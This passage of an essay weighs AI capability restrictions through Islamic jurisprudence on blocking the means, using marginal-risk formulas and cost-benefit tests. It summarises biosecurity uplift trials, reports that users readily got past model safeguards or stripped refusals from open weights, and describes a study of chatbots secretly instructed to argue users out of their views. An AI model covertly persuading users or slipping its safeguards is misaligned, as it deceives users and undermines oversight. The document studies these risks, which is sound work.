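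Supporters of the doctrine agree with him that conjecture alone is not enough. According to *The Tenth Source*, the jurists who allowed credit sales held that knowledge or probability can invalidate a contract but conjecture cannot. The two sides disagree over whether a well-founded estimate is still conjecture. Al-Shatibi's examples suggest testing whether the person making the estimate can point to something specific, such as the buyer's trade or an explicit threat.

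### Four grades or a continuous scale

Auda thinks it inaccurate to assign an act to a fixed grade of probability. He argues that selling weapons, selling grapes or a woman travelling alone may lead to harm in some circumstances and be harmless or even beneficial in others. He proposes instead a continuous spectrum, along which the jurist can move as economic, political and social conditions change.

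He is right that an act has no fixed probability of harm, and writers easily forget this. Okenwa says that insulting idols in front of their worshippers definitely leads to evil, while al-Shatibi says that it probably does. Both may be right about different crowds. But this is an argument against grading acts in the abstract, and it would apply equally to a number such as 70%. Al-Shatibi gives wells different grades because they are in different places.

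The argument for a continuous scale is stronger when the size of the harm varies. Suppose an act always brings a benefit *B* and causes a harm *H* with probability *p*. Leaving aside any special priority for preventing harm, the act is worthwhile on average if *B* is greater than *pH*, so *p* must be below *B/H*. If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, the limit is 50%, which is about where prevailing probability begins. If the harm is a hundred times as large, the limit is 1%. A fixed rule that forbids only acts that are more likely than not to cause harm would therefore permit some acts whose risk of disaster outweighs their benefit, and forbid some worthwhile acts that would probably cause minor harm.

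But a continuous scale gives more freedom to whoever makes the estimate. Auda himself warns that pessimistic jurists or politically motivated authorities could misuse the doctrine. An official who wants to ban something can raise an estimate from 40% to 60% without saying anything obviously false. Moving a case from "rare" to "usual" is harder, because people have some idea of what usually happens and can ask him for examples. For a new AI capability, the precision would often be false, since nobody can tell a 12% chance of misuse from a 17% chance in the first month after release.

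Numerical estimates and grades such as "rare" and "usual" can be combined. The person responsible for a decision could state the estimate as a range, such as 5% to 20% of users, and give the evidence for each end. The grades would then help settle who has to prove what. If the whole range is low, the capability stays available unless the harm is very large. If the range runs from rare to usual, gathering more evidence is more useful than arguing further about the category.

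Someone still has to collect that evidence. Abdul Majid's *Al-Dhara'iʿ In Ijtihad According To Al-Qarāfiyy And Al-Shāṭibiyy* compares the two jurists and concludes that anyone who rules on blocking the means must be an expert in the method. For AI, expertise in legal method is not enough. Auda, discussing custom, notes that Hanafi and Hanbali scholars required a jurist to understand actual conditions, and he sees a role here for statistics and social science. In an AI case, the evidence would include records of what users ask for and tests of what they can do with the answers.

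### Some AI capabilities on the scale

The following placements are provisional. They assume that the system works as described and has no safeguards beyond those mentioned.

| What the company offers | Provisional grade | Evidence the placement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nude pictures made from ordinary photographs, with no check on consent | Certain or nearly so | A sample of orders, to find out how many of the people shown had agreed |
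| Voice copying for a customer who has already used it to impersonate a bank | Probable | The customer's history, and how often people with such a history commit fraud again |
| Finding flaws in any software, open to everyone | Frequent or rare | The share of users who have permission to test the software, and how often others exploit what they find |
| Instructions for making a nerve agent | Rare, if one counts only the share of requests | How many people who ask would try to make it, how much the instructions would help them, and how many people they could kill |
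| Translating and summarizing documents | Rare | None at first, because the burden is on whoever wants a restriction |

The customer who has impersonated a bank is in much the same position as the winemaker. The company knows what he does, so it can refuse him without deciding anything about voice copying in general. Most of its other customers may want to dub films or give a voice to someone who has lost theirs. If the company cannot tell its customers apart, it has to use the rate of harm across all of them, which will probably put the same technology in a lower grade.

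The probability that flaw-finding will lead to harm is hard to estimate because a program's owner and a thief can make the same request, and a log of requests won't show which of them made it. The company can only guess whether harm is frequent or rare until it asks users to prove that they control the software, or follows a sample of the flaws to see whether somebody repaired or exploited them.

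The four grades fail most clearly in the nerve agent case. Many of the people who ask for such instructions may be students, novelists or people testing the safeguards, and anyone planning an attack would still face several difficult steps. Perhaps only a very small share of requests would therefore lead to an attack, and a company that followed the grade alone would answer them all. Comparing *p* with *B/H* gives a more sensible result, because a complete recipe benefits a novelist little and one successful attack would do enormous harm. How much the recipe adds to what a poisoner could find elsewhere needs separate testing.

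Many new capabilities do not belong in the table yet. Al-Shatibi describes frequent but not predominant harm partly as harm that happens many times, and partly as a situation in which nothing tips the judgement either way. These conditions are different, because a company may know from two years of records that 20% of requests are abusive, or it may have released the capability last week and have no records. Putting the second case under "frequent" would treat a lack of records as evidence of harm. It is better to leave the capability out of the table, release it first to a group small enough to observe, and decide beforehand which findings would place it higher or lower on the scale.

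## Measuring what an AI capability makes more likely

For a language model to make an epidemic more likely, somebody has to want to cause one, get useful help from the model, manage everything the model can't do for them, and avoid arrest. A model can therefore answer questions about viruses better than most virologists without raising the risk. A company or regulator has to estimate how likely each step is, then compare the result with what would happen without the model.

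### A chain of probabilities

For deliberate misuse, the expected number of attacks in a year is

*N* × *w* × *t* × *h* × *c* × *e*

Here *N* is the number of people who can use the model, and *w* is the share of them who want to cause the harm. Of those who want to cause it, a share *t* try. Of those who try, a share *h* obtain help that works, from the model or elsewhere. Of those who obtain such help, a share *c* complete all the other steps, such as getting materials. Finally, *e* is the share of those who complete these steps whom nobody stops in time.

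The following numbers are invented, for a model with a million users.

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to carry out an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Share of them who try | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those who obtain working help | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those who complete the other steps | 5% | 5% |
| Share of those whom nobody stops | 50% | 50% |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

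Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other tools they have. In this example, the model makes people four times as likely to obtain working help. The marginal risk is the difference between the two totals, 0.0075 attacks a year, or three extra attacks every 400 years. This risk can be small even when the uplift is large, if almost nobody attempts the task. But so many people already attempt fraud that a slight uplift for fraudsters could add thousands of crimes.

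Errors in the estimates multiply too. If all five shares in the second column are really twice as high, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.32 a year, or about one every three years. If they are all half as high, it falls to one every 3,200 years. Usually some errors will cancel out. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or nearly five. But the errors may well be correlated, since a team that overestimates one share probably overestimates the others.

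The model may change more than one step. If it makes an attack look feasible, more people may try. Raising the share who try from 10% to 20% would double the expected number of attacks with the model, to 0.02 a year. Experiments with volunteers can't detect this effect, because the researchers tell everyone to try.

### Choosing the baseline

An estimate of a model's marginal risk depends on what the risk is assumed to be without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to compare the risk with and without a model whose weights anyone can download. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the likely attackers, and to describe the existing risk and defences. The analyst then has to show how much risk the open model adds, consider how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.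 They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and judged six of them incomplete.

In their trial analyses, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake nude pictures, because people without any skill could now make them of a particular person. For biological weapons, they cited two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet, but those studies used models that are now long out of date. The researchers also warned that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

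Developers have since used marginal risk to justify releases, sometimes with a much less demanding baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a model with downloadable weights, concludes that Beam would not add to the danger from comparable open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam's score hardly matters under Reflection's baseline, because four rivals scored within one percentage point of it.

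It is reasonable to compare a model with its rivals, because holding it back will prevent little harm if criminals can already download something just as good. But the baseline for that comparison rises with every release. Suppose ten companies each publish a model that is 10% more helpful to an attacker than the last. Each company could honestly call its own addition small, although the tenth model would be about 2.6 times as helpful as the model available before the first of these releases.

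A developer could avoid this by reporting two comparisons. Comparing the model with what people can already download shows how much withholding it would help. Comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, shows how much the danger has grown since that was all people had.

### Biology: from knowledge to laboratory work

Researchers have tested the steps of the chain more thoroughly in biology than in most other fields. In the simplest tests, the model answers questions. Reflection reports that Beam got 52% of 107 questions about practical virology entirely right, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Newer tests are closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments.

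Such tests can show that a model has the knowledge, but not whether a novice would know what to ask or whether the model would answer. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests. Since Beam's weights are public, users can also remove its refusals.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use what models know. They gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. With access to several leading models, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with models did better than the experts on three. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

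Ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned, and everyone knew whether they had AI. These flaws make the exact multiple uncertain, but they probably don't explain an effect of this size. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so people who become more skilled at using AI may gain more.

Answering questions on a screen is still far from making anything, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people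 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two success rates, but this is weak evidence of safety. The ratio between the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

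People with models did slightly better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, and those with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

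In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) read the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a cause for the null result other than the one some people took it to prove, that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text. In one task, people had to choose materials at a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, 33 of those used the right ones, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

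These counts are a real chain like the invented one above, and they suggest that finding a workable approach was harder, and the practical work easier, than the original trial indicated. The trial recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong materials and used those instead. Only 21% of the 56 succeeded, compared with 41% of the 29 who had a workable approach. If all 60 participants had received correct advice and done as well as those 29, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the null result may not hold for those models.

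### Plans that nobody carries out

Trials in which people write plans for attacks can cover attacks that no laboratory could safely imitate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest such trials, in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased model, and a third used a search engine and then revised its plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

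The researchers counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The uplift met this standard for radiological plans but not for biological ones. After Amazon, which ran the study, retrained the model and updated its filters, the uplift fell below the threshold. The strict standard protects against false alarms, but it could miss a real effect, such as when a model greatly helps people write new plans but doesn't help them improve old ones.

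Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only guess whether they would work. Gupta and colleagues compared these guesses with how often known past plots had led to attacks. This is a sensible check, though past plotters did not have the model.

In a much smaller trial, Reflection had 20 people without scientific training spend five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56. The company acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Groups of ten are too small to support much of a conclusion, and the trial could not measure uplift at all because every participant used AI.

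The one high score deserves more attention than the averages. If a single success could kill thousands of people, the company needs to know how often somebody does very well, which an average doesn't show. With one high scorer among ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

Volunteers also differ from attackers. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. However, an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. None of these trials can measure how many people would want to attack or how many the police would stop.

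### Persuasion: a strong capability with a small effect

Researchers studying persuasion, unlike those studying biology, can measure the final result directly, at least when it is a change of opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In text conversations about political issues, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. The advantage came largely from speed and volume. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

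Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot to use for their own everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

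The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific payment by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

One reason the covert effect was smaller is that 40% of the people with the biased assistant never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested conversation topics. But this explains only part of the gap. On the fuller three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. If only the 60% who encountered the topic changed their minds, the effect on them was about 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, because the assistant had instructions to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session.

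A regulator who knew only about the contest with the debaters would greatly overestimate what a covertly biased assistant can do. A regulator could also underestimate the harm from AI persuasion, because Velez and colleagues studied only one route to it. A political campaign or a fraudster can start the conversation instead of waiting for a chance to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. For that kind of use, the effect of an open conversation, multiplied by the share of people who reply, may be the better guide.

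### What misuse records count

Once a capability is in use, its developer can look for actual misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped, mostly as accounts of individual cases. These reports are good evidence that somebody has tried a particular kind of misuse, and sometimes of how they did it, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

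Suppose a company bans 40 accounts for fraud in a year. If its monitoring catches 80% of fraudsters, there were 50 of them, and if it catches 10%, there were 400. If the number of bans doubles the next year, there may be more fraud or just better monitoring. The company could estimate what share of fraudsters it catches by having testers imitate them and counting how many testers the monitoring detects.

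Some misuse never reaches the developer's records. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. A company that offers downloadable models may therefore record few incidents only because it can't observe them.

Even a complete record of banned accounts would not measure marginal risk. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write letters might otherwise have written them himself. To find out what the chatbot added, the company would have to know whether he reached more victims or took more money than he would have without it.

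### Shamsuddin's statistical proposal

Jurists have mostly judged conduciveness by scholarly impression, and Shamsuddin wants them to use statistics. In his six-step proposal, researchers collect data from a representative sample, check that the data are reliable, describe them, and analyse them for correlations and other patterns. Jurists then interpret the results under Islamic law and make a decision.

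Shamsuddin's only worked example is hypothetical. Scholars fear that a new social media platform will lead to immodesty and illicit relationships. Researchers survey Muslim users, compare the answers with usage data where they can, and look for features associated with forbidden behaviour. The scholars might then publish guidelines, recommend restricting certain features, or advise people not to use the platform. Shamsuddin gives no figures for this example, and although he calls for clear thresholds, he doesn't propose a number for any of them.

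A more serious problem is that a capability can be correlated with an outcome without making it more likely. People looking for an illicit relationship may prefer private messaging, so private messaging would be correlated with such relationships even if it caused none of them. The biology trials deal with this problem by assigning people to groups at random. A platform could do the same by giving a new feature to a random half of its users, as long as the possible harm is mild enough for the experiment to be ethical.

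He is harder to blame for leaving out a number, because no single threshold would suit both immodest messages and epidemics. Al-Burhani, whom he follows here, had already considered danger as well as frequency. The break-even threshold is the benefit divided by the harm, *B*/*H*, so it differs from case to case. The probability to compare with it is the increase in the chance of harm that the capability causes, since a restriction can't prevent harm that would have happened anyway.

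### When there is no harm to count

Shamsuddin's method requires cases, and there may be none for the worst harms. A few years without an attack don't show that the risk is low. If attacks occurred at random at an average rate of one a year, there would be a 5% chance (e^−3) of three years without one, so three such years make a rate much above one a year unlikely. But they are almost no evidence against the worked example's rate of one attack a century, at which three years would pass without an attack 97% of the time. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 300 years without an attack.

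Al-Burhani's appeal to danger allows a jurist to act without counting how often the harm occurs, but a harm's severity does not make it more probable. It is better to estimate the probability first and then multiply it by the size of the harm, because otherwise a frightening enough story could justify a restriction without any evidence.

The probability has to be estimated from the separate steps. Trials can measure how much help people get and how far they progress with it. Past plots give some idea of how many people try and how many the police stop. Experts must estimate the rest, and their record is mixed. For the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would finish without models and 27% with them. Both figures were far too high, and the predicted advantage did not appear.

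Trial results also go out of date. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published findings about models from mid-2025, and by November Rodriguez and colleagues had reason to expect more uplift from newer models. When a new model does much better at a step where people used to fail, the old result for that step no longer applies.

When an estimate is this uncertain, a regulator can ask how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the regulator would restrict the model in the worked example if it added more than 0.05 attacks a year. The estimate is 0.0075, so it would have to be too low by a factor of nearly seven. That would happen if about 33% of people with working help could complete the other steps, rather than the estimated 5%. A laboratory trial with enough participants to tell 5% from 33% could test part of this. If the estimate had been 0.04, a small error in any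 of the steps would be enough to change the decision, so the regulator would have to study all of them.

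## How frequent harm counts when it is not the usual result

When a capability often leads to harm but most of its uses are innocent, a good estimate of how often the harm occurs does not settle what to do. Muslim jurists argued about such cases mainly by discussing a pair of sales that can hide a loan at interest. In al-Qarafi's version, quoted in *The Tenth Source*, a man sells goods for ten dirhams, payable in a month, and buys them back for five in cash before the month is up. The original buyer now has five dirhams and owes ten, which amounts to 100% interest.

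Malik forbade this pair of sales as a disguised loan, while al-Shafi'i allowed it because each sale is valid on its own. Malik discusses a similar case in his *Muwatta*, an early book of traditions and rulings. A man sells a slave-girl for thirty dinars payable in a month, then buys her back for sixty payable in a year. Malik observes, in the translation in Islamtics' *Business Transactions*, that the seller has his goods back unchanged and is left with thirty dinars soon in exchange for sixty later, which makes him the borrower. Malik evidently cared about what the two sales amounted to, whichever party was borrowing.

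### The case for permission

According to *The Tenth Source*, al-Shafi'i and Abu Hanifa, the founders of the Shafi'i and Hanafi schools, held that the law permits sale because its benefit normally outweighs its harm. In their view, a sale loses this permission only if harm is known or probable, and harm that happens often, but not in most cases, doesn't meet either condition.

*Theory and Application of Sadd al-Dhara’i‘ (Blocking the Means) in Shafi‘iyya School* (Salleh, Kashim and colleagues, 2019) quotes al-Shafi'i as saying that only something in a contract itself can spoil it, not an assumption or a habit. It also reports al-Shatibi's defence that al-Shafi'i never permitted usury but would not accuse a person whose purpose was unclear. A man who means the two sales as a loan may still be sinning, even though a court would uphold both contracts.

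Al-Shafi'i's rule has the practical advantage that traders can tell whether a sale is valid by reading its terms. Malik's followers also had to compare the prices, dates and goods in both sales. Al-Qarafi mentions a saying that these sales lead to "a thousand questions" peculiar to Malik.

In an AI case, al-Shafi'i's argument is strongest against punishing individuals. If 20% of the people who ask for help with a certain kind of software are thieves, a company that closes all their accounts treats four honest people as criminals for every thief it stops. The argument is weaker against a change to the product, because a company that adds a filter accuses nobody. The argument also ignores how bad the harm is. Neither a 20% chance of a small fraud nor a 20% chance of a massacre makes the harm probable, so the permission would stand in both cases.

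### Malik's three reasons

According to *The Tenth Source*, Malik's first reason is that the law should respond to what actually happens. If an act causes many evils, people have good reason to take precautions against it, even if most instances are harmless. This reason doesn't depend on religion. If a fraudster uses an AI model to steal someone's savings, the victim's loss is just as great even if most of the model's other users were writing school essays.

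His second reason is a conflict between two principles, that acts are permissible by default and that people have a right not to be injured. Malik gave the right priority because the injuries were so numerous. A secular authority can accept this too, though not as an absolute rule, since almost every useful thing injures somebody. The reason is stronger for AI than for credit sales, because the borrower in a disguised loan has agreed to the deal, while the victim of a fraud or a poisoning has not and may never have used the system.

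The third reason is that the Prophet forbade things that often lead to evil, though they usually don't. Besides the ban on mosques over graves, *The Tenth Source* lists bans on a woman traveling without a relative, on proposing marriage to a woman during her waiting period after a previous marriage, and on a lender accepting gifts from his debtor. A secular state has similar precedents. For example, legislatures forbid drunk driving even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone.

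Such precedents prove less than they seem to, because many of the forbidden acts are easy to give up. A lender can do without presents, and a drunk driver can take a taxi. The ban on women's travel is different, since a woman who has no relative to go with her may lose her work or education. Precedents of this kind therefore support blocking frequent harm much more strongly when the restriction is a small burden than when it is a large one.

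Malik and al-Shafi'i may also have been judging different acts. Probably only a minority of all credit sales hide a loan. But few people would buy something on credit for ten and soon sell it back to the same man for five unless they needed the cash. The price may have fallen, or the buyer may regret his purchase, but harm may well be probable when the act is defined this narrowly. If so, a jurist who accepted al-Shafi'i's standard of proof could reach Malik's ruling.

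Malik's school did not block every opportunity for abuse. *The Tenth Source* quotes Ibn al-'Arabi, a Maliki jurist, on why a guardian may buy property from an orphan in his care, even though he could easily cheat the child. Ibn al-'Arabi answers that the law has entrusted the guardian with the decision, and that blocking applies only to means that lead to something scripture expressly forbids. *The Tenth Source* objects that Maliki books do not keep to that second limit.

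### Rare harm and grave harm

Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328), the Hanbali jurist who taught Ibn al-Qayyim, went further than Malik in one respect. According to Shamsuddin, he would forbid an act that only occasionally leads to something prohibited, unless a greater benefit offsets the harm. Al-Shatibi permits acts that rarely cause harm because he presumes that lawful acts are mostly beneficial, while Ibn Taymiyya checks whether the benefit exists.

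A very small chance of harm is enough to justify restricting an AI capability when its benefit is close to zero, as with a nerve agent recipe. Most capabilities have an obvious benefit, so a chance that small makes no difference to whether they should be restricted.

Ibn Taymiyya had a similar rule, which Al-Otaibi (العتيبي) quotes in *أسس السياسة الشرعية*, an Arabic work on Islamic public policy. An act that the law forbids only because it could lead to a wrong becomes allowed for the sake of a greater benefit. For example, Muslims avoid voluntary prayer at certain times of day so that it does not lead to bowing to the sun. They may still say a prayer at those times if it has a particular occasion, because the occasion would otherwise pass.

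Al-Otaibi requires the harm to be certain or usual, or else so grave that caution requires preventing it even if it is not frequent. Al-Burhani also lets gravity make up for infrequency, but neither explains how much gravity is needed as frequency falls. Multiplying gravity by frequency gives a way to calculate this. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million both amount to an expected loss of $10.

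### Rate and count

Malik's word "numerous" can refer to the share of acts that cause harm or to the number of harms. In a medieval market the two were linked closely enough that a jurist seldom had to choose between them, but a widely used AI system can cause many harms even when only a small share of its uses are harmful.

Suppose that people use a system a billion times a day and that one use in ten million is harmful. If *n* is the number of uses and *p* is the probability that a use is harmful, the expected number of harmful uses is *np*:

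1,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 100 a day

If a system is used a billion times a day and 99.99999% of those uses are harmless, the other 100 uses a day add up to 36,500 harmful uses a year. Neither the percentage nor the yearly count is enough to decide whether to restrict the system.

Al-Zarkashi, a fourteenth-century jurist whom Shamsuddin also cites, would block harmless acts as a precaution when they are mixed with acts that lead to something forbidden. That is sensible when half of the acts are harmless. In this example, it would mean stopping 9,999,999 harmless uses to prevent one harmful one. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm the one use would cause compared with the benefit of the others.

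### When a total ban pays

Let *H* be the harm from one harmful use and *b* the average benefit of a use, both measured in money. Money is a crude measure of injury, but it puts harm and benefit in the same unit. As with marginal risk, *H* and *b* should count only what the capability adds.

A ban on all *n* uses prevents an expected harm of *npH* and gives up a benefit of *nb*. It therefore pays if *npH* is greater than *nb*. Dividing both sides by *n* leaves

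*pH* > *b*

The number of uses cancels out, so the test is the same as for a single act. Suppose one use in ten million is harmful, each harmful use does $1 million of harm, and the average use is worth $0.20. Then *pH* is $0.10, less than the value of the average use, so the ban fails the test. On average, it would prevent $100 million of harm a day and destroy $200 million of benefit at a billion daily uses, or prevent $100 and destroy $200 at a thousand. A large number of victims is a reason to look for a remedy, but scale alone does not justify a ban.

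Jurists might not weigh a dollar of harm and a dollar of benefit equally. Al-Otaibi reports al-Shatibi's view that the law forbids a permissible act when it leads to harm that equals or exceeds its benefit. Malik's second reason could justify a further adjustment, because the harm falls on strangers while the users get the benefit. If a regulator gives harm to strangers double weight, the $0.10 of harm counts as $0.20, which equals the benefit, so al-Shatibi's rule would support the ban. A regulator who uses such a weight should state it, because it can change the result.

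### When a partial measure pays

The Malikis had ways to deal with frequent harm without a ban. Al-Qarafi discusses craftsmen who alter goods so much that the owners may not recognize them, and porters who may take some of the food they carry. Workers normally hold goods on trust and do not pay for losses, but Malik's school made these workers liable, which discouraged theft and left the trades open. Al-Otaibi says more generally that blocking should go only as far as needed to prevent the harm, and should not cover every form of the act.

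For a filter, let *r* be the share of harm it prevents and *s* the share of benefit it destroys. It pays if

*r* × *p* × *H* > *s* × *b*

Suppose the filter prevents 80% of the harm and loses 1% of the benefit. Per use, it prevents 0.8 × $0.10 = $0.08 of harm and loses 0.01 × $0.20 = $0.002 of benefit. The harm prevented far exceeds the benefit lost, so the filter passes in the same case where the ban fails. At a billion uses a day, it would stop 80 of the 100 harmful uses.

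The result changes if each harmful use does more damage:

| Harm from one harmful use | Expected harm per use | Net gain per use from a ban | Net gain per use from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.10 | −$0.10 | $0.078 |
| $10 million | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.798 |
| $100 million | $10.00 | $9.80 | $7.998 |

At $10 million, the ban passes its own test comfortably, since $1.00 is greater than $0.20. But almost all of that gain is available from the filter. Once the filter is in place, a ban would prevent the remaining $0.20 of expected harm per use and destroy the remaining $0.198 of benefit, for a gain of a fifth of a cent. If the filter stopped 81% of the harm instead of 80%, the ban would be the worse choice. A ban is better than a filter only if

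(1 − *r*) × *p* × *H* > (1 − *s*) × *b*

With these figures, a ban is better than doing nothing only if a harmful use costs at least $2 million, and better than the filter only if it costs at least $9.9 million. If the cost is between those amounts, someone who compares the ban only with doing nothing will choose the ban, even though the filter is better.

At $1 million, the filter keeps its advantage even if the estimate of *r* is far off. If many people reword a refused request and get through, *r* will be lower than the share of requests the filter catches at first, but the filter is still worth using as long as it prevents more than 2% of the harm.

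Errors in *s* are more dangerous because *s* is a share of the benefit, not of the requests. A filter might refuse only 1% of requests, but if those came from hospital engineers checking their own networks, each could be worth fifty times the average. The filter would then remove half of the total benefit, or $0.10 per use, and would fail. The most valuable requests may well resemble the harmful ones, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a filter sacrifices little benefit.

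### When scale changes the answer

The number of uses cancels out only if every use adds the same harm and the same benefit. Crowding is one exception. Salleh and colleagues give the example of the pilgrimage to Mecca, where people have died in crushes around the pillars at which pilgrims throw stones. An extra pilgrim adds to everyone's danger when the crowd is packed but endangers nobody when the space is half empty. The Saudi government limits the number of pilgrims, which Salleh and colleagues describe as a form of blocking the means.

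Fake recordings may do a similar kind of harm. A few of them deceive a few people, but when they are everywhere, people may stop believing genuine recordings too. Suppose each use brings $0.20 of benefit, and the harm from each use rises in proportion to the number of uses, reaching $0.10 at a billion uses a day. One more use then adds $0.20 of harm, $0.10 directly and $0.10 by making the other billion uses slightly more harmful. Beyond a billion uses, each extra use does more harm than good, even though the average use still does about twice as much good as harm. The right response is a limit on volume, as with the pilgrims.

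Benefits can also level off as use grows. The first billion uses a day may include most of the translations and repairs that people need, while the next billion are worth only $0.05 each. If the expected harm is still $0.10 per use, the extra uses do more harm than good. The Saudi policy also accounts for this by giving priority to people who have never made the pilgrimage over those who go every year.

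When harm is irreversible, scale matters because estimates can be wrong. Suppose that *p* is ten times higher than the company thought, and that the company takes a week to find out. At a billion uses a day, 7,000 harmful uses will have happened by then, compared with seven at a million uses a day. The error is expensive but can be put right if the company can compensate the victims, which it can't do if they are dead. This is a reason to let use grow gradually, although a company with only seven cases may also take longer than a week to notice.

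Scale has the opposite effect on safeguards with a fixed cost. If the filter costs $10 million to build and gains $0.078 per use, it pays for itself after about 128 million uses. A system with a billion uses a day reaches that number in about three hours, while one with a thousand uses a day would need 351 years. So a regulator can reasonably require a very large company to build expensive safeguards that would make no sense for a small one.

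### When nobody knows the probability

The formulas are hardest to use for catastrophes, because *p* is too small to observe. Suppose a successful attack would kill 10,000 people and a government counts each death as a loss of $10 million, so *H* is $100 billion. If each use has a benefit of $0.20, a ban does more good than harm when more than one use in 500 billion leads to such an attack. At a billion uses a day, that rate means one attack every 500 days. The company would need about four years without an attack to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

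An estimate built from separate steps is more useful. In the earlier example, a model with a million users adds 0.0075 attacks a year. At $100 billion an attack, this comes to $750 of expected harm per user each year. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five either way, the range is $150 to $3,750. Whether a ban is worthwhile within that range depends on how much the model is worth to its users. The filter that prevents 80% of the harm and removes 1% of the benefit would prevent at least $120 of harm per user each year, so it would be worthwhile throughout the range unless the average user gained more than $12,000 a year from the model.

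If $150 and $3,750 are equally likely to be right, the expected harm is $1,950, so using only the middle figure of $750 understates the danger. Because high estimates dominate the average, anyone who proposes one should have to support it with evidence about a particular step, such as a trial in which novices succeeded more often than expected.

The losses a measure causes are usually easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe. A company can sample the requests its filter refuses, ask the people who made them what they needed, and estimate how much they lost by being refused. If they lost very little, the regulator can require the filter on weak evidence of danger. A ban that would take a useful system away from everyone needs much better evidence.

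## Whose intention counts, and how it can be known

A regulator can calculate whether a ban or a filter does more good than harm without knowing what anyone intended. Yet most people think intention matters. They would judge a company that builds a tool for burglars more harshly than one that builds a tool for locksmiths, even if the two tools were identical. Muslim jurists disagree about how much intention should count, partly because some consider the intention of the person who acts and others that of the person he helps.

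### Result, purpose and outward form

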